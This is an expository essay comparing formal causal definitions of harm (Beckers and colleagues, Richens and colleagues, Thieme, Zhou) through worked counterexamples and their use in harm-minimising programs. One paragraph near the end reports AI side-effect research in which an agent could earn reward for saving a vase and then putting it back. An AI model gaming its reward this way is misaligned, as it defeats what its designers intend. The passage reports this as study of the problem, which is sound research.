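A soldier has fallen into a river and is drowning. His officer stands on the bank and is responsible for helping him if he can. Two enemy snipers are watching. The first will shoot if the officer swims out to the soldier, and the second will shoot if he does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper shoots the soldier dead.

Let *R* be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, *S*₁ and *S*₂ be 1 if the first and second snipers shoot, and *D* be 1 if the soldier dies. The equations are:

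- *S*₁ = *R*.
- *S*₂ = not-*R*.
- *D* = 0 if *R* = 1 and neither sniper shoots; otherwise *D* = 1.

| Change to the model | *S*₁ | *S*₂ | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what actually happened) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Officer attempts a rescue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Officer attempts a rescue, *S*₁ held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Life has utility 1 and death has utility 0. If the default were 0, nobody could have harmed the soldier, so the default must be above 0 and H1 holds. The first sniper did not actually shoot, so the investigator can hold *S*₁ at 0 while changing *R* to 1. The soldier then lives, so H2 holds as well. The officer therefore harmed the soldier by staying on the bank, even though the soldier would have died either way.

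H3 does not rule out this case, because it excludes only cases in which the alternative would have left the person worse off, and here the alternative is an equally bad death. The officer therefore strictly harmed the soldier by this definition.

On the default-action definition, the officer's total harm is 0, even if the default is to attempt a rescue. His direct harm is also 0, because if we block the arrows from the officer to both snipers, the second sniper still shoots and the soldier dies. The harm is 1 only if we block the arrow to the first sniper and leave the other open, and Richens and colleagues say that this is not the harm people have in mind. In their view, the default-utility definition amounts to calculating the harm along every set of paths and taking the largest.

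However, Richens and colleagues' equations don't support their claim that the second sniper clearly harmed the soldier. If the officer stays on the bank, the soldier drowns, so *D* is 1 whether or not anyone shoots. The shot therefore makes no difference, whichever facts we hold fixed. The default-utility definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier but the sniper who shot him did not, while the default-action definition implies that neither of them harmed him.

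As with Batman's heart attack, the remedy is to add a variable that records how the soldier dies. Let *N* be 1 if he drowns, which happens only if nobody rescues him and nobody shoots him first. In the revised model, he dies if either sniper shoots or if *N* = 1. Because he did not actually drown, we can hold *N* at 0 while removing the second sniper's shot. He then lives, so the second sniper strictly harmed him. But the officer still strictly harmed him as well, so adding *N* does not remove the counterexample.

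The repaired model is also awkward for the default-action definition. The sniper's total harm is still 0, because the soldier would otherwise have drowned. Blocking the arrow from the shot to the drowning gives a direct harm of 1. But that arrow does not run through another person's reaction, so the rule of excluding other people's reactions would not block it, and the sniper, like the officer, would count as doing no harm.

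Beckers and colleagues mention the drowning soldier only in passing in the 2024 version of *Quantifying Harm*, calling it a more complicated variant of their own case of the officer and the enemy spy, which they set aside. The 2026 version does not discuss the drowning soldier. The error comes from the test of causation, but a definition of harm that relies on that test still gives the wrong answer.

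The test is also hard to correct, because the officer's case closely resembles Batman's. The heart attack stops Batman's heart, which keeps the cannonball from killing him. The officer's inaction similarly leads to one shot and prevents the other. Apart from the drowning, the main difference is that the cannonball's effect depends on whether Batman's heart has stopped, whereas the first sniper reacts directly to the officer. A test that used only the equations would have to rely on that difference to count the heart attack as harmful but not the officer's inaction.

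Adding norms to the test might distinguish an officer who orders a shooting from one who says nothing. It is less likely to clear the officer on the bank, since he had a responsibility to help and did not try.

### A choice between two children

In the repaired model, a rescue attempt would also have strictly harmed the soldier. The first sniper would have shot him, and we could hold fixed that the second sniper did not shoot and that the soldier did not drown. A simpler case is the mother who must choose between her two children, where both options count as strict harm. Beckers and colleagues compare it to "Sophie's choice", after the novel with the same dilemma.

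Let *X* be the number of the child she chooses, and let *L*₁ and *L*₂ be 1 if the first and second child live. Suppose her utility is 1 if both live, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does, and the default utility is 1. She chooses the first child.

| Change to the model | *L*₁ | *L*₂ | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what actually happened) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| She chooses the second child | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
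| She chooses the second child, *L*₁ held at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Her utility is below the default, so H1 holds. The last row satisfies H2, and H3 holds because 0.5 is no more than 0.5. Her choice therefore strictly harms her, and the opposite choice would too, by the same reasoning. Under the formal version of the counterfactual comparative account, neither choice harms her, since the alternative is never better.

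Beckers and colleagues use the case to illustrate how strict harm differs from that account, and don't treat it as a difficulty for their own view. But the verdict is hard to accept. Whoever forced the mother to choose harmed her, because both children would otherwise have lived, but her own decision left her no worse off than the only alternative would have.

How much this false verdict matters depends on how the definition is used. *Quantifying Harm* defines the amount of harm as the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower, minus the actual utility. Either choice therefore harms the mother by 0.5, so a program that minimized harm would correctly treat the two options as equal. The false verdict matters more when a court uses the definition to decide who should pay compensation, because the court then has to find some other reason to excuse the person who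 made the choice.

### Whether strict harm reduces to the rival definition

The earlier example of Batman's heart attack showed that strict harm is not simply the default-action measure, maximized over all defaults and cut off at the default utility. Richens and colleagues claim that it is, and their argument shows where the claim goes wrong.

If H3 implied H2, as they argue, irrelevant facts would count as harming people. Suppose we add the colour of Batman's cape to the model as a variable that affects nothing else. He would have died in a cape of any colour, so his actual death is no better than the alternative, and H3 holds. Its utility is also below the default. If H3 implied H2, the colour of his cape would therefore have strictly harmed him. But H2 fails, because the colour makes no difference to his death whichever facts we hold fixed.

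The argument does work when the alternative would have been better, because H2 is then satisfied even if we hold nothing fixed. When the alternative would have been equally bad, H3 is satisfied automatically, so the result depends only on H2. The next table compares the measures in four such cases.

| Event | Actual utility | Utility under the alternative | Best utility with facts held fixed | Strict harm? | Largest total harm over all defaults |
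|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of Batman's cape | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| Batman's heart attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| Officer stays on the bank | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| Mother chooses the first child | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | yes | 0 |

Richens and colleagues use the officer's case against the default-utility definition. Beckers and colleagues can't answer this objection by counting only strict harm, because strict harm does not reduce to Richens and colleagues' measure. If it did, the officer would not have strictly harmed the soldier.

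Neither the 2024 version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* nor the 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* replies to the claim directly. But the discussion of H3 in the 2022 version already answers it by identifying the cases of equal utility as the ones where strict harm and the counterfactual comparative account disagree.

### A golf club that would have stopped a robber

The soldier and the mother are counterexamples to H2. Another counterexample targets H1 and does not depend on holding any facts fixed. Richens and colleagues were unsure whether the rule against intervening on parts of the outcome limits the definition to actions with a single outcome, so they chose a case that works either way.

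Alice can give Bob her golf clubs but has no obligation to. Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare if he were holding a club. Alice, unaware of this, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs Bob. According to Richens and colleagues, Alice merely failed to benefit Bob, just as Batman failed to benefit Robin when he kept his clubs and no robber was involved.

Let Bob's utility be 1 if he has the clubs and keeps his money, 0.5 if he has no clubs but keeps his money, and 0 if he has no clubs and Eve robs him. The natural default is 0.5, his utility if nobody gives him anything or robs him. His actual utility is 0, so H1 holds. If Alice had given him the clubs, his utility would have been 1, so H2 and H3 hold too. Under the definition, Alice therefore strictly harmed Bob.

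No other default would give the desired result, which is that Eve harmed Bob and Alice did not. H1 mentions only the outcome and the default, and Alice and Eve contributed to the same outcome. Both also satisfy H2 and H3, because Bob would have been better off if either had acted differently. There are therefore only two possibilities:

- If the default is 0 or lower, H1 fails, and neither Alice nor Eve harmed Bob.
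- If the default is above 0, H1 holds, and both of them strictly harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues say in a footnote that the default should depend on the context, although a single number is enough for their examples. A context-dependent default does not help here, because Alice and Eve act in the same context. The default could separate them only if it depended on whose action we are judging, as it does in the default-action definition. If Alice's default is to keep her clubs and Eve's is not to rob anyone, Alice causes a harm of 0 and Eve causes a harm of 0.5.

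The formula in *Quantifying Harm* makes the problem worse by assigning Eve and Alice the same amount of harm. By this formula, Eve harmed Bob by 0.5, the difference between his utility without the robbery and his actual utility. Alice's clubs would have raised his utility to 1, but the formula counts only the part of the loss below the default, so she also harmed him by 0.5.

Beckers and colleagues accept that Alice harmed Bob. They reply that causing someone to lose his money to a robber is quite different from causing him to go without golf clubs. Their default is the same in both stories, but the victim falls below it only in the story with the robber. They add that Alice is not to blame. In their view, Richens and colleagues have to deny the harm only because they base the default on Alice's obligations, which are the same with or without a robber.

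This reply is consistent, and Alice's ignorance doesn't count against it, because people often cause harm without knowing it. The default-action definition also has an odd result. If Alice knew about Eve and kept the clubs because she wanted Eve to rob Bob, her harm would still be 0 as long as keeping them was the default. One could say that her knowledge obliged her to lend Bob a club, but then we would have to settle that moral question before applying the definition.

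But if we accept that Alice harmed Bob, we must accept many other harms too. Suppose that ten of Bob's neighbours each own a spare club, and that any one of the clubs would have deterred Eve. By keeping her club, each neighbour strictly harmed Bob as much as Eve did. More generally, once a person's utility is below the default, anyone who could have raised it and did not has harmed her, provided that the model includes the helpful action as an option.

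For a program, "do no harm" would then include a duty to help people up to the default. Isaac Asimov's fictional "zeroth law" of robotics, which Richens and colleagues mention, separately forbids a robot to harm humanity and to allow harm through inaction. Under the default-utility definition, the first demand would already cover much of the second. Some designers might want a program to have a duty to help, but most people who tell a machine to do no harm probably mean something narrower.

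### Money stolen and given back

In the remaining counterexample, the definition does not count a harmful act as harm. Bob has $1. Alice hacks into his credit card account and steals $*K*. Bob's colleague Eve takes pity on him and gives him $*K*, so he again has $1. Richens and colleagues hold that Alice harmed Bob and Eve benefited him, since one person's kindness should not by default cancel the harm another has done.

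Let *A* be the amount Alice steals from Bob and *E* the amount Eve gives him. Eve replaces whatever Alice took, so *E* = *A*. Bob's money, which is also his utility, is *B* = 1 − *A* + *E*. The obvious default utility is 1, the amount he started with. His actual utility is also 1, so H1 fails and the theft does not count as harming him.

H2 would be satisfied. Eve actually gave Bob $*K*, so we can hold her gift fixed while removing the theft, which leaves him with $(1 + *K*). The default-action definition makes the same comparison when we block the arrow from *A* to *E*, and it gives a direct harm of *K*. Only H1 stands in the way, so one might try a higher default. With the default at *d*, the harm is

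max{0, min(*d*, 1 + *K*) − 1}.

For a theft of $5, this gives:

| Default utility | Harm of the theft |
|---|---|
| $1 | $0 |
| $3 | $2 |
| $6 | $5 |
| $10 | $5 |

The harm equals the amount stolen only if the default is at least 1 + *K*. If Alice steals $50 instead of $5, the default must be at least $51. The default therefore has to rise with the amount stolen, although Bob was never entitled to expect more than his original dollar. A default that is a function of the context could do this, because the context determines how much Alice steals. But the only reason to choose such a function would be to get the desired answer.

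Beckers and colleagues define benefit symmetrically to harm, so an action benefits someone only if the outcome is above a default for benefits. If that default is also $1, their analysis implies that the theft did not harm Bob and that Eve's refund did not benefit him.

Beckers and colleagues reply in the 2024 version that the objection treats harm as a moral notion, close to blame. There is some support for this in Richens and colleagues' remark that we may want to punish Alice in proportion to the harm and reward Eve, which are both moral responses. The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* does not discuss this case or the protective golf club.

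The objection still holds when nobody is morally to blame, however. Suppose that a forest fire destroys a farmer's barn and his insurer pays him its full value. The fire surely harmed the farmer, because otherwise it is hard to say what the insurer was paying him for.

A better reply, which Beckers and colleagues do not make, is to measure the outcome soon after the harmful event. They mention when discussing Batman's death that a model can have separate variables for separate times. If the outcome is Bob's money after the theft but before the refund, his utility is 1 − *K*, and the default of $1 gives a harm of exactly *K*. Likewise, if the outcome is measured the day after the fire, the farmer's loss is the value of his barn.

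The drawback of this repair is that the modeller must choose when to measure the outcome. Halfway through an operation, a patient is worse off than she would have been without it, so measuring the outcome then implies that the surgeon strictly harmed her, even if she later recovers completely. And if a bank's software instantly reverses a fraudulent payment, there is no moment when the customer is short of money.

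### Thresholds and the robbed lottery winner

H1 resembles the causal accounts of harm, which require a bad state. Elizabeth Harman's version lists pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death as bad states. Richens and colleagues argue that turning such a list into a general definition seems to require a threshold, a level of utility that separates bad states from all others. They see the default utility as such a threshold, although they grant that it varies from case to case.

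Their objection to thresholds is the case of a lottery winner who wins $10 million and loses half of it to a thief. The theft surely harmed her, but she still has $5 million, which is not a bad state to be in. Any fixed threshold low enough to describe a bad state will miss the harm, and raising it above $5 million would imply that almost everyone is in a bad state.

A default that depends on the context handles this better. Winning the lottery is part of the background to the theft, so the default can be $10 million for the winner and far less for someone who never bought a ticket. With that default, the thief harmed the winner by $5 million. H2 also avoids one fault of a pure threshold view, because someone far below the default has not been harmed unless somebody's action caused her to be there rather than somewhere better.

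Beckers and colleagues cite some evidence that people use defaults of this kind. In experiments by Rigoli and colleagues, people made different choices between the same gambles depending on whether the context was one of low or high rewards, even though they knew that the context did not affect the odds. Rigoli and colleagues concluded that the context changes people's utilities, but Beckers and colleagues think a change in the default would explain the results equally well. The evidence is indirect because the participants chose between gambles and did not judge whether anyone was harmed.

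It also leaves open how to find the default in a new case. The lottery suggests using whatever the person had just before the action. This rule gives the right answer for the winner, but for Bob it gives the $1 default that hides the theft. The rule also brings back the before-and-after comparison, which failed for the boy whose mother made his symptoms chronic.

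## A doctor who follows the guidelines: choosing the baseline and the alternatives

The default-action definition also depends on choosing the right default. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes a standard, reliable medicine, to which her patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than his original condition. They say that she clearly harmed him. But the obvious default for a doctor is to follow clinical guidelines, which she did. The definition then compares the patient's outcome with itself, so the harm is 0 however bad the reaction was.

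The default-utility definition gives the right result in this case. Suppose the patient's utility was 0.8 with his original condition and 0.2 after the reaction. Without the medicine it would have stayed at 0.8, so the prescription strictly harmed him on any default above 0.2. A lower default would be hard to justify.

Richens and colleagues treat a default only as a point of comparison. They would compare the medicine with no treatment, which gives a harm of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They also reply that the morally preferable action can be harmful under their definition. If treatment 1 were unavailable, treatment 2 might be the right choice because it saves 80% of patients instead of 50%, but its expected harm would still be 0.1.

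This answers the 2022 version of the objection, that doing what is morally preferable can cause harm by accident. In their 2024 version, Beckers and colleagues refer instead to a "perfectly reasonable default action" and ask what makes an action a legitimate default. They say the notion of a default has little purpose if any action can be one. They also point out that Richens and colleagues set out to answer whether an agent's action caused harm, but answered only whether it caused harm relative to a chosen default.

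Some philosophers would accept that result. According to Alastair Norcross, an act can have worse results than one alternative and better results than another, but there is no further fact about whether it really harms anyone. He allows that people may keep using the word "harm" if they interpret it suitably. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston 2025) defends the standard account against this view. A programmer who accepted Norcross's position would still have to decide which alternative her program should use for comparison.

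### Four deaths and three defaults

Richens and colleagues consider several variations on the two-drug example. In four of them a patient dies, and which default seems natural depends on the details of the case. The next table gives the harm for each possible default, using the same eight kinds of patient as before.

| What happened before the patient died | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 | Their choice |
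|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor gave treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | no treatment |
| A doctor gave no treatment, although guidelines required treatment 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | treatment 1 |
| A doctor gave treatment 2, as guidelines required | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | no treatment |
| A bystander with no duty of care gave no treatment | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | no treatment |

The patient in the second row died untreated, so she was not robust. Treatment 1 would have saved her unless she was resistant to it. The probability of resistance is 40%, so the harm is 0.6. The other entries are calculated the same way.

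The neglectful doctor and the bystander have identical rows, and only the doctor's duty explains why Richens and colleagues choose different defaults for them. Guidelines also applied to the doctor who gave treatment 2, but Richens and colleagues set them aside in that case because they ask whether receiving the treatment harmed the patient. That wording suggests a comparison with not receiving it, whatever the doctor was supposed to do.

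This has some independent support. Researchers usually describe a medicine's risks by comparing patients who took it with a control group, and they did so long before anyone needed to answer Beckers and colleagues. No treatment is therefore the natural default when the question is about the medicine. The standard of care is a natural default when the question is about the doctor's conduct, and by that standard she did no harm. Beckers and colleagues would say that this second question is about blame. But they also say that the doctor, not just the medicine, harmed the patient, and a program that has to choose a treatment before anyone has asked a question cannot use the question's wording to pick a default.

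A simple rule would be never to use the actual action as the default. This would give the desired verdict in the allergic reaction case, but it would also imply that the bystander harmed the patient and that Batman harmed Robin by keeping his golf clubs. In both of those cases, the desired verdict of no harm depends on the agent's actual action being the default.

Another rule gives the desired verdict in all four rows. Under this rule, the harm of an action is its harm compared with doing nothing or, if the agent had a duty, compared with doing that duty, whichever is larger. A designer could adopt the rule in advance, without knowing which verdict she wanted. But it goes wrong if the guidelines require treatment 2, the more dangerous drug. Giving treatment 1 then has an expected harm of 0.16, because 16% of patients would die after treatment 1 but survive after treatment 2. Giving treatment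 2 has an expected harm of only 0.1, measured against no treatment. Both drugs have the same survival rate, so a program that penalized harm by this rule would choose treatment 2, the drug the default-action definition was meant to help it avoid.

Even "no treatment" can be ambiguous. Richens and colleagues describe a badly designed trial in which patients who do not get the drug get extra care. Suppose the drug is treatment 1 and the extra care would save 30% of the patients who would otherwise die untreated, independently of whether they are resistant to the drug. The extra care then raises the survival rate without the drug from 50% to 65%, so the comparison depends on whether "no treatment" includes that care.

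| Comparison for treatment 1 | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| no drug, with the extra care | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| no drug, without the extra care | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

In the first row, the drug harms 6% of patients although it never makes anyone ill. These patients are resistant to the drug, and they die because taking it meant losing the care that would have saved them. The second row is the right comparison for judging the drug itself. A patient deciding whether to enter the trial should use the first row, because she would lose that care if she entered.

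### A broken arm and a second pill

The default-utility definition considers every alternative in the model, so the modeller doesn't have to choose a default action but must decide which alternatives to include. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a case from Seana Shiffrin. Betty is drowning in a fast-moving river, and Veronica grabs her arm and pulls her out, accidentally breaking a bone in it. Shiffrin says the rescue harmed Betty because Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking her arm. Klocksiem also thinks a rescue without the injury seems possible.

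Suppose the model contains only two actions, leaving Betty in the river and pulling her out in a way that breaks her arm. Beckers and colleagues say that Veronica then did not harm Betty by rescuing her, as long as drowning is worse for Betty than being alive with a broken arm. If we add a third action, a rescue that leaves her arm intact, the answer depends on the default. Veronica harmed Betty if the default is Betty's utility when she is safe and unhurt, but not if it is her utility when she drowns.

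Beckers and colleagues call the lower default defensible because getting out alive is presumably all that matters to Betty. But that is a claim about her utilities, not about the default. If survival were all that mattered to her, both rescues would have the same utility, and H2 would fail whatever the default was. The lower default also wrongly implies that Veronica would not have harmed Betty even if she had broken Betty's arm on purpose.

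The result for the two-action model is also less secure than it looks. When Beckers and colleagues analysed the self-driving car that hit a fence, they included a variable for the collision it avoided. We can likewise add a variable for whether the river sweeps Betty away. It did not, so we can hold that fact fixed while removing the rescue. Betty is then safe and her arm is intact. With a default of 1, the rescue therefore harmed her, though not strictly, even if Veronica had no gentler way to rescue her. The two cases have the same structure, but Beckers and colleagues reach different verdicts because they included the averted disaster in only one of the models.

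Whether Barney harmed himself depends on how the modeller divides up his choices. On Monday he took pill A, which partly cured him. On Tuesday he skipped pill B, which would have completed the cure. Beckers and colleagues discuss only Monday's choice, which did not harm him. If the default is a full cure, he strictly harmed himself on Tuesday.

A modeller could also represent the whole treatment with one variable whose values are neither pill, only pill A, only pill B, and both. Taking only pill A then strictly harms Barney, because taking both was an alternative. This need not contradict the earlier result, since "taking pill A" and "taking only pill A" describe different things. But the harm would be attributed to the whole plan if a program plans the course of treatment at once, and to Tuesday's decision if it decides each day separately. This could affect who is held responsible if a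 different doctor was on duty on Tuesday.

### The tumour that the system missed

The dispute about the missed brain tumour involves both the choice of baseline and the choice of alternatives. The family uses a human reading of the scan as the baseline, while the hospital considers only outcomes that were possible under its policy of using the AI system. Beckers and colleagues say that this can be modelled as a disagreement about the default utility, but the hospital's argument is about the alternatives.

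On their definition, the hospital's restriction would not help it much. Let *C* be 1 if the system classifies the scan as showing a tumour and 0 if it does not. Setting *C* to 1 leads to surgery, and the patient lives. An intervention can set *C* to 1 even if the system could not have given that answer for that scan. So even in a model where the system reads every scan, the mistaken classification strictly harmed the patient, provided that the default utility is higher than the utility of his death. To avoid this result, the hospital would have to leave *C* out of the model or set the default so low that no fatal mistake could count as harm.

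The default-action definition makes the disagreement between the two sides clearer. Suppose that 1,000 patients have operable tumours and that surgery saves everyone whose tumour is found. The system misses 50 of these tumours and human readers would miss 100, including 20 that the system also misses. With human reading as the default, the system harms 30 patients and benefits 80. A patient who dies after the system misses his tumour would have had a 60% chance of surviving with a human reader, so the expected harm to him is 0.6.

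The family can therefore be right that the system probably harmed this patient even if, as the hospital says, it saves 50 more lives overall. Saving those lives may justify using the system, but it does not undo the harm to the 30. If the hospital made its own policy the default, harm and benefit would both be 0 for every patient, so the hospital could never conclude that its policy had harmed or helped anyone.

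### Alternatives that are relevant to the person's life

In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Aaron Thieme looks for a principle that would select the relevant alternatives. In his main example, Arya has a painful disease and must take one of three drugs. The red drug would cure her completely. Of the two blue drugs, one would relieve some symptoms but leave her with a life not worth living, and the other would leave her even worse off. She takes the better blue drug, and if she hadn't, she would have taken the worse one. The counterfactual comparative account therefore implies that her choice benefited her.

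Thieme begins instead with a question about the person: is her life close enough to the best one available to be worth wanting for her? His account then works as follows:

1. List the outcomes that the agent's available acts would bring about.
2. Group each outcome with the best or the worst one, depending on which it resembles more in how well the person fares. Lifetime well-being matters most, but particular pleasures and pains also count, as does whether her life gets better or worse over time.
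3. Group the acts in the same way. An act that belongs to the worse group harms the person overall if she would have been better off with an act from the other group. An act from the better group benefits her overall if she would otherwise have been worse off.

If all outcomes are equally good for the person, every act is neutral. Both blue drugs are in the worse group, so Arya's choice harmed her.

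This works well in Betty's case. Being alive with a broken arm is much more like being safe and unhurt than like drowning, so Veronica benefited her overall whether or not a gentler rescue was possible. The account also needs no default for the allergic reaction. The doctor could prescribe the medicine or not, and prescribing it led to the worse outcome, so she harmed her patient even though she followed the guidelines.

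But whenever a choice has only two possible outcomes, the account implies that choosing the one that is worse for a person harms him. So the bystander harmed the patient if he could have saved him, and Batman harmed Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Thieme's principle selects alternatives by how the person would fare, so it cannot distinguish someone who had a duty to help from someone who did not.

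Adding worse alternatives can also turn a harm into a benefit. In one of Thieme's examples, Claire runs a hedge fund and can keep her investments or buy into company X, Y or Z. Keeping them would go very well for her, X would bring a slight loss, and Y or Z would ruin her. She chooses X, and Thieme concludes that this benefits her overall, because the result is much closer to the best outcome than to the worst. If Y and Z had not been available, X would have been the worst option, and choosing it would have harmed her. A car manufacturer could exploit this by programming its cars with several ways to kill the driver, so that only bruising him would count as a benefit.

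Thieme also accepts that it can be vague whether an outcome is close enough to the best. In a version of Arya's case with four drugs, the second-best drug gives her a life that is barely worth living. He thinks this drug benefits her, but grants that someone with a stricter standard could reasonably say it harms her. A programmer would have to settle such cases with a numerical threshold, which would work much like a default utility.

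### Worse off than before

Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends the view that an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than she was before. This baseline does not depend on a list of alternatives. The account covers harm in some respect, and he thinks one can easily build an account of overall harm from it. He relies on common-sense judgments about causation without committing to a theory of it, though he assumes that simple counterfactual theories are false.

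The next table applies both accounts to the main cases. It treats the hospital as a single agent because Thieme's account covers only one agent's acts.

| Case | Thieme: overall | Zhou: in some respect |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine sets off an allergic reaction | harm | harm |
| Doctor neglects a patient she could have saved | harm | harm, if her neglect caused the death |
| Bystander ignores a patient he could have saved | harm | harm, if his inaction caused the death |
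| Veronica breaks Betty's arm while rescuing her | benefit | harm |
| Barney takes pill A on Monday | benefit | no harm |
| Barney skips pill B on Tuesday | harm | no harm |
| Hospital's system misses a tumour that a human would have found | harm, if a human reading was available | harm, if the mistake caused the death |

On Zhou's account, the medicine harmed the patient who had the allergic reaction because it made him worse off than he was before. The guidelines and the doctor's other options do not matter. The account also implies that the rescue harmed Betty, as Shiffrin holds, but for a different reason. Her arm was intact before Veronica grabbed it, so the rescue harmed her in that respect even if no gentler rescue was possible. This is compatible with Thieme's verdict that the rescue benefited her overall.

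The account is less helpful when someone fails to act. A patient who dies is worse off than before, so the only question is whether the doctor's neglect, the bystander's inaction or the missed tumour caused the death. People may well blame the doctor's neglect but not the bystander's inaction. If they do so because the doctor had a duty to treat the patient, her duty still affects the verdict, as it did when Richens and colleagues chose her default.

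The historical baseline also has trouble with harms that stop someone from getting better. Barney is no worse off on Tuesday night than on Monday night, so by this baseline skipping pill B did not harm him, even though it prevented a full cure. The mother whose drug made her son's symptoms chronic likewise left him no worse off than before. In *What it means to suffer harm*, Zhou responds to objections that a person can suffer harm without becoming worse off than she was. Even if his responses succeed, a designer should be wary of this baseline, because a program that used it could stop a sick person from recovering and record no harm.

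Researchers faced a similar choice when they designed penalties for the side effects of an AI agent's actions. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind studied penalties for making parts of the environment harder to reach than they were in a baseline state. If the baseline was the starting state, the agent had a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, such as a person eating sushi from a conveyor belt. If the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent could earn a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Alexander Turner and colleagues instead compared each action with doing nothing at that step. This "stepwise inaction" baseline removed the reason to put the vase back, but also gave the agent no credit for undoing its own effects, such as closing a door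 it had opened. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but they still used a baseline policy to keep the agent from interfering with other events.

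## How much harm, and to how many people

To choose between two harmful options, a program needs a measure of how much harm each would do. In the expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* (May 2026, still under review), Beckers and colleagues extend their yes-or-no definition of harm to a quantitative one. They then combine the amounts of harm across uncertain contexts and across people.

Suppose an action *x* led to the outcome *o*. The investigator lists every alternative *x′* and outcome *o′* for which *x*, as opposed to *x′*, caused *o*, as opposed to *o′*. For each of these contrasts she calculates

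max{0, min(*d*, *U*(*o′*)) − *U*(*o*)},

where *d* is the default utility. The harm is the largest of the results, or 0 if the list is empty. It is above 0 exactly when conditions H1 and H2 hold.

In one example, Alice's restaurant bill comes to $100. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and the default is 0.2 because a 20% tip is customary. The restaurant accepts only cash tips. If Alice has just $5 in cash and leaves all of it, the waiter's utility is below the default, but she does no harm because she could not have given him more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

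If she has $30, minimizing harm is no longer the same as maximizing utility. The waiter is best off with all $30, but any tip of at least $20, the default, does no harm.

The formula leaves out H3, the extra condition for strict harm, because Beckers and colleagues think it rarely matters, but it does matter for the self-driving car that hit a fence to avoid a stationary car. Suppose that hitting the fence leaves Bob with a utility of 0.4 instead of 0.5, while the collision would still leave him with 0 and the default is still 1. Steering into the fence then does a harm of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, because we can hold fixed that the collision did not happen. If the car does nothing, the collision does happen, and the only better outcome to compare it with is hitting the fence. The harm of doing nothing is therefore only 0.4, so a car that minimized harm would choose the collision, even though it is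 worse for Bob. Beckers and colleagues mention a strict version of the measure, which is 0 whenever H3 fails. This version gives 0 for steering and 0.4 for doing nothing, so it is safer for a program that chooses actions.

When the context is uncertain, the simplest method is to multiply the harm in each context by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable at utility 0.5, while an operation would cure him (utility 1) with probability 0.9 and otherwise kill him (utility 0). If the default is full health, the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the medicine and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the operation. (Beckers and colleagues give figures that amount to 0.5 and 0.1, apparently because they measure from the default even where no option would have reached it. The ranking is the same.)

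If the patient is used to the medicine, the default might be 0.5. The medicine then does no harm, and the operation still has an expected harm of 0.05. Beckers and colleagues welcome this result because it captures the idea that one should not risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed. But a program that minimized harm would also reject an operation that killed one patient in a million, because the benefit of raising patients above the default does not offset any harm.

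### Where 16% and 20% come from

Beckers and colleagues take recovery as the default for the two drugs with the same survival rate, since effective treatments exist. The expected harm of a treatment is then the share of patients whose death it causes. Beckers and colleagues had published the figures of 16% and 20% in the conference version without deriving them.

Of the patients who receive treatment 1, the 20% who are neither robust nor responsive to the drug die. Allergy to treatment 2 is independent of both factors, so 80% of those who died would have lived on treatment 2. Treatment 1 is therefore a but-for cause of death for 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the patients who receive it. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did.

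The but-for test also gives 16% for treatment 2, because the drug kills the 20% who are allergic to it and 80% of those would have lived on treatment 1. The remaining 4% are again those whom no option could save. Beckers and colleagues count them as harmed because treatment 2 can kill them only by preempting the disease. They do not write out the model, but two extra variables are enough. Let *K* be 1 if the drug kills the patient and *Q* be 1 if the disease does. When one of these patients gets treatment 2, *K* = 1 and *Q* = 0. If we hold *Q* at 0 and take away the drug, she lives, so the drug caused her death, just as the heart attack caused Batman's. If she gets treatment 1, the disease kills her, and holding facts fixed does not save her.

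| Measure | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-action definition, default of no treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| But-for test against every alternative | 46% | 16% | 16% |
| Default-utility definition, default of recovery | 46% | 16% | 20% |

The 46%, which Beckers and colleagues do not calculate, are the untreated patients whom at least one of the drugs would have saved.

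On the default-utility definition, treatment 2 is more harmful than treatment 1 only because of the 4% of patients who would have died anyway. Even that difference depends on a detail missing from the story. Suppose treatment 2 destroys the disease in everyone who takes it, but sets off a fatal reaction in allergic patients. A patient in the 4% who dies after treatment 1 did not have an allergic reaction, so we can hold that fact fixed while switching her to treatment 2, which then cures her. In this model, treatment 1 also caused her death, so both treatments harm 20% of patients and are tied again.

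### The best option for each patient

Richens and colleagues object that this definition compares every drug with the best option for each patient. Treatment 1 leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would, yet under the definition it harms 16% of patients. They would call it less effective than treatment 2 for those patients, rather than harmful. They accept that comparing with the best option may suit a doctor who can foresee how each patient will respond, but say that people don't usually describe the harms of medicines this way.

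The number needed to harm is a standard statistic in medical trials. *Interpreting Risk and Impact Measures in Nursing Research* defines it as the number of people who must receive an intervention for one additional adverse event to occur, compared with a reference or control group. The control group may receive standard treatment or a placebo, not whatever would have been best for each person.

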